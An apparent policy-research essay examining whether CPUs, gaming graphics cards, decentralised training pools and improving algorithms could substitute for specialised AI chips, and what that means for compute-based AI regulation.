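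AMD has repeatedly raised its forecast for the server CPU market. It first expected growth of about 18% a year, then 35%, which would bring the market to $120 billion by 2030. Three months later it raised the 2030 figure to about $220 billion, as Wang (2026) reports in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*. AMD's slides, reproduced by Saleem (2026) in *AMD Says It Now Controls Nearly Half Of The Data Center CPU*, forecast that an "AI" market will grow from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. The CPU slide gives a growth rate of over 50% a year, which implies CPU sales of at most $29 billion in 2025. So even a company that sells CPUs expects the CPU market to grow only from about 14% to about 16% of the size of the AI market.

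### Complements and substitutes

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that demand for one raises demand for the other. They are substitutes if one can replace the other. A rule that limits AI chips becomes ineffective only if CPUs are substitutes for those chips.

Suppose each agent task needs *a* seconds on an AI chip and *c* seconds on a CPU core. With A chips and C cores, the system can complete at most

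tasks per second = the smaller of (A ÷ a) and (C ÷ c).

If an operator has 1,000 AI chips and each task needs 10 seconds on one of them, the system can't complete more than 100 tasks per second, however many CPUs the operator adds. More CPUs only help it reach that limit, though this can take a lot of them. Adiletta and colleagues mention a production system with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs.

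Sales of AI chips are still growing. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and AMD's GPU sales grew alongside its CPU sales. OpenAI has chosen AMD CPUs to manage its own custom AI chips. AMD (2026) attributes growing demand for both CPUs and accelerators to agents. In a market growing this fast, sales of both could rise even if CPUs were replacing some AI chips, but there is no sign that this is happening.

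CPUs can replace AI chips in a more limited way, by reducing *a*. An agent that calls a calculator doesn't need a model good enough to do the sum itself. Toolformer, which uses a model with 6 billion weights, beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on a set of mathematics problems. This doesn't work for every task. Raj and colleagues note that a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned for coding solved only 3% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 54.6%. Tools can let a given number of AI chips do more work, but hard tasks still need a capable model and the hardware to run it.

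### SLIDE: a CPU beats a GPU

The best-known attempt to train neural networks faster on a CPU than on a GPU is SLIDE, which Chen, Medini and colleagues at Rice University and Intel released in 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020. Often only a few of the units (neurons) in a layer respond strongly to a given input, because their weights resemble it. SLIDE finds these neurons with a form of hashing that turns each neuron's weights and each input into short codes, which usually match if the weights and input are similar. It sorts the neurons into tables by code, and for each input it calculates and updates only the neurons with a matching code. It re-sorts the tables from time to time as the weights change.

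SLIDE replaces a large, regular matrix multiplication with many scattered memory lookups, which suit a CPU better than a GPU. On a product-recommendation task, it took one hour on a 44-core CPU to reach the accuracy that Google's TensorFlow software reached in 3.5 hours on an Nvidia V100 GPU.

The comparison changed the algorithm as well as the chip. SLIDE was also over 10 times faster than TensorFlow on the same CPU, so with the ordinary algorithm on both chips, the GPU would have been about three times faster than the CPU. The network also suited SLIDE unusually well. It had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons followed by about 670,000 outputs, one for each product, and SLIDE could skip more than 99% of those outputs. Most layers in a language model are far narrower, so there is less to skip, and looking up the right neurons cancels out more of the time saved.

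In 2021 Daghaghi and colleagues made SLIDE up to seven times faster on the same CPU by using vector instructions and numbers with fewer bits. Anshumali Shrivastava, one of SLIDE's inventors, co-founded ThirdAI, which in 2023 announced a language model with 2.5 billion weights trained entirely on CPUs. No frontier developer has publicly adopted the method. The idea of using only part of a network for each input has succeeded in mixture-of-experts models, but these choose whole blocks of weights rather than single neurons. Each block is still a matrix, so GPUs can multiply it efficiently.

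### Running sparse models from CPU memory

Mixture-of-experts models are the best opportunity for CPUs, because they need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights take up about 340 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, more than four H100s can hold. Ordinary server memory can hold them at a much lower cost. For each token, the computer reads only the 37 billion weights that the model uses.

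KTransformers, a system that Chen, Xie and colleagues presented in 2025, splits the work between a GPU and CPUs. The GPU handles attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, and the other parts of the model that every token uses. The experts' weights stay in CPU memory. Once the model has chosen experts for a token, the GPU sends the CPU a few thousand numbers representing that token, and the CPU multiplies them by the experts' weights and sends back the result. Sending these numbers takes far less time than moving the weights to the GPU would. According to the project's documentation, a server with two Intel CPUs and one gaming GPU runs the DeepSeek models at about 14 tokens per second.

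Intel's Xeon 6980P CPU reads about 845 billion bytes per second with the fastest memory it supports. DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits per weight requires reading 18.5 billion bytes per token. By a rough calculation, the CPU alone could therefore generate at most about 45 tokens per second for a single user, which is faster than most people read. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but the same approach works for newer models of this type if the server has enough memory.

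Serving many users is much harder. An AI chip is efficient when it processes about 300 tokens for each set of weights it reads. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes only one token in 32, and the operator needs a batch of around 10,000 tokens to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Companies handle batches this large by spreading the experts over many AI chips with fast links, which ordinary CPU servers lack. Running from CPU memory is therefore practical for an individual, a small firm or a government that wants a few copies of a stolen or openly released model, but it is a poor way to run millions of agents.

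### Matrix units in server CPUs

KTransformers depends on the matrix units in Intel's server CPUs, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). *CoX-MoE* (2026) reports that Intel has included them since its 2022 generation. They hold blocks of a matrix in two-dimensional registers and multiply whole blocks at a time. According to the paper, this brings CPUs closer to the RTX 6000 Ada, a high-end workstation GPU that does about 364 trillion operations per second.

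The software is still awkward. AMX reaches full speed only if one of the matrices is stored in a special order. KTransformers rearranges the experts' weights in advance, but according to *HiNa-MoE* (2026), standard GPU software then can't read them. The paper proposes a way to keep the ordinary order. Problems like this slow adoption but don't set a lasting limit.

The Xeon 6980P, a CPU, has about a quarter of the H100's peak arithmetic speed and a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Because the ratio between the two is nearly the same, a single Xeon behaves roughly like a small H100. Nvidia's B200, from about the same time as the Xeon, is around nine times faster on both measures. Even with one Xeon for every B200, the CPUs would provide only about 10% of the total arithmetic capacity, and they would be busy running tools.

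Server CPUs could together provide substantial computing power, though less than AI chips. If AMD's forecast of server CPU sales in 2030 is right and all the money went on chips like the Xeon 6980P at its list price, the world would buy about 18 million of them that year, with the combined peak arithmetic performance of 4.7 million H100s. At its late-2026 pace, Broadcom would ship more computing power than that in a year in TPUs alone. But the CPUs would still provide more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used at the end of 2025. CPUs will also improve by 2030. In October 2025 Intel and AMD announced a shared standard for matrix instructions, intended for everything from laptops to servers.

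CPU makers have little reason to add many more matrix circuits, because most server software can't use them and buyers would pay for silicon they don't need. A CPU with far more matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory would in effect be an AI chip, whatever its maker called it, and could reach a performance threshold written for AI chips.

### Training on CPUs

Training a frontier model on CPUs is harder than running one, mainly because of the network between servers. The example training run of 10^26 operations would need about 120,000 Xeons for three months, or 60,000 servers with two Xeons each. The simplest way to divide the work is to give every server a copy of the weights and its own share of the text, then average the servers' corrections to the weights. Each server performs about 6 operations per weight for every token it processes, and sends about 4 bytes per weight at each averaging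 step.

A server running at 40% of peak speed with 25 billion bytes per second of network capacity has to process about 5,600 tokens between averaging steps, or it will spend more time communicating than calculating. Across 60,000 servers, that is about 340 million tokens per step. DeepSeek used at most about 63 million per step for V3, and much larger steps usually waste computation. The same run on H100s needs only about 21 million tokens per step and 4,000 servers of eight chips each, usually with a fast network connection for every chip.

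Engineers could reduce the traffic by dividing the model itself between servers, so that each server exchanges corrections for only its own part. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, about six parts would be enough on these figures. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its weights for each token, which makes it easier for a CPU to run but harder for a network of CPUs to train. DeepSeek-V3's servers would still have to average corrections for all the weights, which raises the communication relative to the arithmetic about 18-fold.

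Training would still be possible for a government willing to accept delays and higher costs, and better network equipment would help. Buying CPUs might also attract less attention from chip sellers. The Xeons in the example would cost $1.5 billion, about 5% of the world's 2025 spending on server CPUs implied by AMD's slides, and a buyer could spread the orders over several years and suppliers. The finished installation would be harder to hide, because the processors alone would draw 60 megawatts.

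## Gaming graphics cards, singly and pooled

Gaming GPUs are a closer substitute for AI chips than CPUs are. Nvidia's gaming cards and data-centre GPUs have related designs, both with matrix circuits, and most AI software runs on either. But gaming cards have less memory, slower memory and no fast link to other cards.

| | RTX 5090 gaming card | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 210 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
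| Memory | 32 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 trillion bytes per second | 3.35 trillion bytes per second |
| Fastest link to another GPU | About 128 billion bytes per second | 900 billion bytes per second |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $34,000 |

The link speeds count traffic in both directions. An H100 reaches 900 billion bytes per second with the other chips in its own machine, but only 100 billion with chips elsewhere in the cluster, according to *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024). Nvidia no longer puts dedicated links on its gaming cards, so an RTX 5090 has to exchange data with other cards through its motherboard slot.

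The gaming card is ahead per dollar on every technical measure in the table, so it is a bargain for anyone whose model fits on one card. A larger model needs many cards, and the slow links between them become a drawback.

### Running a model on one card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming GPU were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It calculated that the older RTX 4090 could hold a model with about 28 billion weights and the RTX 5090 one with about 40 billion. This assumes that each weight is stored at about 4 bits (0.54 bytes), and that the card also needs about 7 gigabytes for the working data of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 gigabytes for other software. By the same figures, the RTX 5090 could generate at most about 80 tokens per second with the largest model that fits.

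Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) within these limits with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. It was 6.3 months on an index that includes both tests, so that result is not independent of them. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months.

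The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Models that reason at length also need more memory for working data, which Epoch AI puts at about 15 gigabytes for a 20,000-token answer. By its formula, that would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 to about 25 billion weights. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory. Keeping some weights in CPU memory, as KTransformers does, allows larger models at lower speed.

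Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer estimate for gaming cards in late November 2026. Its more recent figures cover open models of any size, most of which need far more memory than one card has. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind closed models on average since January. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills.

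A 2026 LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, also provides better evidence on benchmark tuning. It used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. If small models are tuned to a similar degree, their true lag could be one to two years rather than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months.

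One practitioner's forecast suggests a similar lag, though it is only a guess. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that an RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was behind the best closed models, so the gaming card would be nearly two years behind the frontier.

Even a lag of two years would matter for a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading widely, but it would matter less for a rule about the frontier, which will have moved on by then. A gaming card also serves only a few users at a time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that anyone who wants to run an open model at scale still needs specialised hardware, usually in a data centre.

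### Why pooling is hard

A single RTX 5090 would need about 38,000 years for the example training run of 10^26 operations, so developers would have to pool many cards. One owner could put them all in the same building. More radically, many owners could connect their cards over the internet, which Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training. They reserve "distributed training" for a run that one organisation spreads over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Distributed training still uses AI chips, so it does little to blur the line between them and other hardware.

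The main obstacle to decentralised training is the home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 million bits per second. If every participant held a copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and exchanged corrections to all its weights after each batch of text, each exchange would take about eight days and training would take 5,000 years. Each exchange could finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million weights.

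Participants can reduce the traffic by communicating less often. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with everyone else's. This cuts the traffic up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data centre to reach the same result.

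Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined compression with less frequent exchanges. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. Each participant recorded the changes it left out and added most of that remainder to the next round. With download speeds of 500 million bits per second and upload speeds of 110 million, an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

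The resulting model has 72 billion weights and scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, at the usual 6 operations per weight and token. This is good evidence that ordinary internet links can support a fairly large training run. It is little evidence about gaming cards, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs. Each participant held a full copy of the model, which takes up roughly a terabyte during training.

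To train a model of that size on gaming cards, developers have to split it so that each card holds a few layers and passes its results to the card holding the next few. Splitting becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between cards but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each byte. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to expect larger pooled runs. It also describes an earlier run in which volunteers with consumer hardware did in 22 days what would have taken a server with eight V100 GPUs more than three months.

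Reinforcement learning suits pools better than ordinary training does, because each machine can generate attempts at a task by itself, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. But the model had only 32 billion weights, about the limit for one gaming card. Kryś and colleagues also cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether pooling caused this.

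### The Pluralis-8B run

The start-up Pluralis Research ran the most direct test of gaming cards between 14 May and 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor machines, connected over the internet and coordinated by a system also called Agora, helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Training continued throughout, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

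Pluralis split the model into seven stages. Without compression, a 4,096-token text produces about 671 million bits at each boundary between stages. Sending this over a connection of 200 million bits per second would take more than three seconds, while a stage needed only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations. Pluralis designed the model so that participants could send a much shorter list of numbers and recover the rest exactly, which cut this traffic 100-fold.

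Several machines held copies of the same stage, and the copies diverged as they trained on different texts. To keep them similar, the machines averaged 5% of their weights in the background every 20 steps, covering all the weights every 400 steps.

The size of the run follows from the usual formula:

6 × 8.6 billion weights × 500 billion tokens ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Avraham and colleagues measured a slightly higher total, 3.1 × 10^22, perhaps because the machines recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. The example run of 10^26 operations is almost 4,000 times the formula's figure.

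The pool was small by data-centre standards. Its combined peak speed was at most about 40,000 trillion FLOP/s, equal to 40 H100s. It also processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, so about 25 H100s in a data centre could have done the job in the same time. Those 25 chips would have cost less than $1 million at the H100's launch price.

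Over the whole run, 55% of contributors' machines used RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, 22% used L40S cards, which Nvidia sells for data centres, and the rest used professional workstation cards. Avraham and colleagues call this hardware "predominantly consumer GPUs", which is only loosely true. By late June the gaming cards' share had fallen to about 40%, and the L40S was the most common model. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer usually has, which suggests that a lot of the machines were servers.

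Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Its machines ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the pool's peak speed, and it kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages.

The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained in a data centre for comparison. Both runs used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effects of unreliable machines but not of compression.

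A much larger pool would face problems that this run mostly avoided. Pluralis admitted at most about 60 outside machines at once, yet the messages the machines used to find one another took nine to ten times as long after outsiders joined. Adding copies of a stage also makes it harder to keep them similar. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists further obstacles, such as incompatible software, firewalls and slow uploads, and describes them as unsolved at large scale. Its experiments only covered models of up to about a billion weights.

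If a pool like this could grow without losing efficiency, it would need about 180,000 machines to complete 10^26 operations in three months. Pluralis received over three million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, and nearly all were repeats. The entry requirements partly explain the low turnout, since contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of its own memory, plus 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast connection.

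### Could a pool reach the frontier?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that pooled training at frontier scale was probably technically feasible, but that its developers were unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade.

The technical argument starts from INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024 with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger. That model would also need about eight times as much text, so the run could use 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data while the chips keep working could allow another fourfold increase. Together these steps would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still well below 10^26. The conclusion also depends on combining other methods that, as Epoch AI acknowledges, nobody has tested together at this scale.

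The forecast about hardware relies partly on growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both rates continued, pools would catch up in 2031, after about five and a half years. This date is very sensitive to the rates. If pooled runs grew only tenfold a year, catching up would take about ten years.

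Fast growth is also easier from a tiny base. Neither of the 2026 runs described here continued the trend. Earlier runs on Epoch AI's list used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 20-fold growth would put the record at around 10^25 by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest run of its kind in March, used less than a twentieth of that.

To estimate how far pools could grow, Epoch AI also looks at earlier projects that pooled computing power from many owners. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A pool that sustained this speed for 100 days could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

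Folding@home makes pooling look easier than it would be for AI training. Each volunteer's computer works on its own piece of a simulation and rarely needs to communicate, so a slow connection hardly matters. Kryś and colleagues also caution against applying the project's total computing power directly to AI, because the two kinds of computation are very different. The project reached its peak only briefly, when the Covid-19 pandemic attracted new volunteers.

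With newer hardware, however, a crowd as large as Folding@home's could in principle train a model that takes about 10^26 operations, but only if nearly all of its members owned the fastest gaming card. According to Kryś and colleagues, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. The same number of RTX 5090s, running at the 24% of peak speed that Pluralis achieved, could do that many operations in 100 days. They would cost $560 million at the launch price.

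Epoch AI's other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network it values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing around a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison shows how much private owners will invest when a network pays them directly for their computing, although Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models because their chips are built only for mining. An AI pool would need a comparable source of income, such as selling access to the model. The start-ups working on decentralised AI had raised only about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

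Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent because people mined it largely on graphics cards until 2022. This shows that payment can draw gaming cards into a network. But mining, like protein simulation, needs very little communication between machines.

From these comparisons Epoch AI infers that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but its own figures suggest less room. The largest active network it found, Templar, ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak was less than three times as high, and a network bought with Bitcoin's money would be about 400 times larger than Templar. This makes Epoch AI's doubts about gathering the hardware more convincing. Templar is also the network that trained Covenant-72B, so much of its hardware was data-centre GPUs, and a larger network of that kind would not make gaming cards more important.

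### What gaming cards from 2012 could have trained

Slow links and scattered owners are problems with pooling, not with gaming cards themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu removed both problems in a thought experiment about Nvidia's GTX 580. In 2012, researchers used two of these cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that persuaded many others to adopt neural networks. Erdil and Besiroglu used a simulator to find the largest model that anyone with an unlimited budget could have trained on such cards in three months while keeping the cards above 80% of their peak efficiency.

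Erdil and Besiroglu arrived at a run of about 10^26 FLOP, which they describe as large enough for a model as big as GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million gaming cards, costing around $5 billion and drawing almost 4 gigawatts at 244 watts each. For GPT-4, OpenAI needed only about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPUs, which Erdil and Besiroglu price at $400 million.

The simulation assumes ideal conditions and includes some guesses about the card's performance. It also gives each card a network connection more than 60 times as fast as a typical home upload speed, so it describes a giant data centre full of gaming cards rather than a pool of volunteers' cards. And nobody in 2012 knew how to design or train a model like GPT-4.

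Even with these caveats, the result suggests that gaming cards with no matrix circuits and only 3 gigabytes of memory could have done the arithmetic, at about 12 times the cost in chips. Specialised chips made such a run affordable and much easier to organise.

### If gaming cards mattered

If gaming cards became a practical way to train frontier models, separability would fall sharply. Regulators would have to either cover millions of ordinary users' cards or exempt them, as US export rules partly do, and miss some frontier computation. They also don't know how much computing power people could pool from consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues call for an estimate but don't make one.

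Tracking gaming cards would intrude on privacy much more than tracking AI chips. Officials can track most AI chips by asking companies what they keep in their data centres. To track gaming cards, they would need records of what individuals own, and perhaps of what they run at home. Restrictions on pooling could also reduce privacy. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised methods let people help train a model on their private data without giving it to a company.

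These measures may be unnecessary, because a pool large enough for frontier training would probably attract attention. A volunteer project has to advertise for members, and Pluralis published a live dashboard with the locations of its machines. A single buyer who put 150,000 RTX 5090s in one place, as in the earlier example, would need 86 megawatts for the cards alone. Officials could deal with the organiser or the site's owner and leave other people's gaming cards alone.

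A pool could be harder to stop than to notice. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks whose participants coordinate among themselves, so that nobody can shut the network down. They add that no training network had become fully decentralised by 2025. Agora wasn't fully decentralised in 2026 either. A central server decided which machines could join, and Pluralis could have ended the run by switching off its own machines, which held the first and last stages.

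Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls on AI chips to remain useful. Low-communication training changes where developers can compute but does not reduce the amount of computation they need, and the largest companies can use the same methods on better hardware. Epoch AI concludes that, in practice, pools set a lower limit on the size of model that regulators can control through large data centres. Based on the 2026 runs, that limit is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for pools of data-centre GPUs, but only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for a pool that relied heavily on gaming cards.

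## Could better algorithms remove the need for specialised chips?

Pools that rely heavily on gaming cards can train a model with about 3 × 10^22 operations, thousands of times fewer than the example frontier run of 10^26. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields, is rising quickly, so the same cards will be able to train better models in future. There is strong evidence that any fixed capability, such as finding security flaws as well as today's best models do, will need less and less computation. This evidence does little to show that the best models of the day will also need less, and so could be trained on ordinary hardware, because the largest developers can use better algorithms too.

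### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two claims with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the algorithms determine how well the resulting model performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

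where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

This has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

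Suppose a large developer can use 10^26 operations to train a model and a small one can use 10^22, and algorithms then become ten times as efficient. The small developer can now train a model that used to take 10^23 operations, and the large one can train a model that would have taken 10^27. The large developer still has 10,000 times as much computation. A rule meant to cover the frontier therefore works as well as before, but a rule meant to stop developers from reaching one particular ability is weaker, because that ability now takes a tenth of the computation it used to.

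In practice, the gap between developers can widen or narrow. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest investors have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret, which can widen the gap. It can narrow on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no accuracy. A leading developer can also narrow the gap by releasing its model's weights, which saves everyone else the cost of training.

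Ceilings matter most for dangerous abilities. If a model on ordinary hardware can already help someone make a biological weapon, a better model in a data centre hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues hope developers can use leading models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do, but they warn biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

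### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, based on 230 language models. The computation needed to reach a given performance, measured by how well a model predicts text, halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold reduction per year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also ends before models learned to reason at length.

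A newer estimate is about twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues place the results of many different tests on a single scale of capability. They then assume that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimate k from families of models that a company trained in several sizes with similar methods, and then work out b for every other model. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Epoch AI's summary, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the reduction at about sixfold per year. Test scores reflect later training as well as pretraining, which helps explain the higher figure. The estimate is fragile, though, because k comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

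Researchers can also skip the statistical model and track the least computation anyone has used to reach a given score. In an appendix to the same paper, this method gives reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about tenfold. Similar comparisons of models from 2023 to 2025 give 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the results are averaged. In one case, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model was more capable but took about a tenth of the computation to train.

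These rates are high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and the count then excludes the computation that went into the stronger model. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests. Some of the savings in training are offset by higher running costs. For example, the small Qwen3 model reasons at such length that it costs more to use than its larger predecessor.

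The right rate depends on the question. A threefold rate is probably too low for predicting how soon others will reproduce an existing model. But if a treaty stopped frontier training, the fast catch-up rates would probably not last, because developers would have no new, stronger models to learn from.

All these estimates also leave out some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard just to keep ever faster chips busy. If a company uses the same share of its chips' peak speed as it did last year, this work doesn't show up as algorithmic progress. Anyone moving frontier methods to gaming cards would have to do similar work for those cards.

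### From a frontier run to a pool of gaming cards

The Pluralis-8B run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. For a pool like that to reproduce a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, algorithms would have to become about 3,800 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, this takes

years = log(3,800) ÷ log(g).

Counting from December 2026, the pool would get there in 7.5 years (mid-2034) at threefold growth and in 4.6 years (mid-2031) at sixfold growth. At the tenfold catch-up rate, it would take 3.6 years.

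The calculation assumes that the pool never grows and its cards never improve. If the cards' speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as it did for GPUs up to 2021, the same budget would be enough after about 6 years at threefold growth or 4 years at sixfold. The calculation also assumes, in the pool's favour, that its members can learn the new methods, which companies may keep secret, that the methods work over slow links between cards, and that the finished model is cheap enough to run.

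By the time the pool caught up, the frontier would have advanced too. A developer still using 10^26 FLOP could then train a model that would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with today's algorithms.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models after pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 per year, seven times as fast. Log-perplexity also falls when a developer uses more computation, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast.

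The acceleration is uncertain. Scores on capability tests have not accelerated to the same degree, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that the effect is an artefact. Either way, a forecast that assumes one fixed rate until 2034 deserves little confidence.

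### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put the total gain at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed a small transformer's modern features one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most features had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the inventions they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other improvements included, the total stayed below 100-fold.

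Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text, using models of up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

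A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

People with ordinary hardware can still benefit from most algorithmic progress, because gaming cards are well past the scale at which transformers become worthwhile. The Pluralis pool used twice as much computation as the 2023 level at which Gundlach and colleagues find large gains. People do miss out on most of the progress at 10^16 FLOP, where ten years of it may have brought a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

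The finding causes a different problem for the example, because part of the measured "progress" comes from growth in developers' computation. Developers of notable models have increased their computation about fourfold per year, so a scale-dependent invention brings them a larger gain each year even if nobody invents anything else. A capability fixed at 10^26 FLOP doesn't benefit from this growth, and the computation it requires falls only when someone finds a new improvement.

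Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

At 2.1-fold per year, the example would take about 11 years instead of 4.6 or 7.5, and even that rate includes the effect of growing budgets. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way from very small models, and their result is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. Their analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. It is therefore safer to treat their work as a reason to distrust smooth forecasts than as a better forecast.

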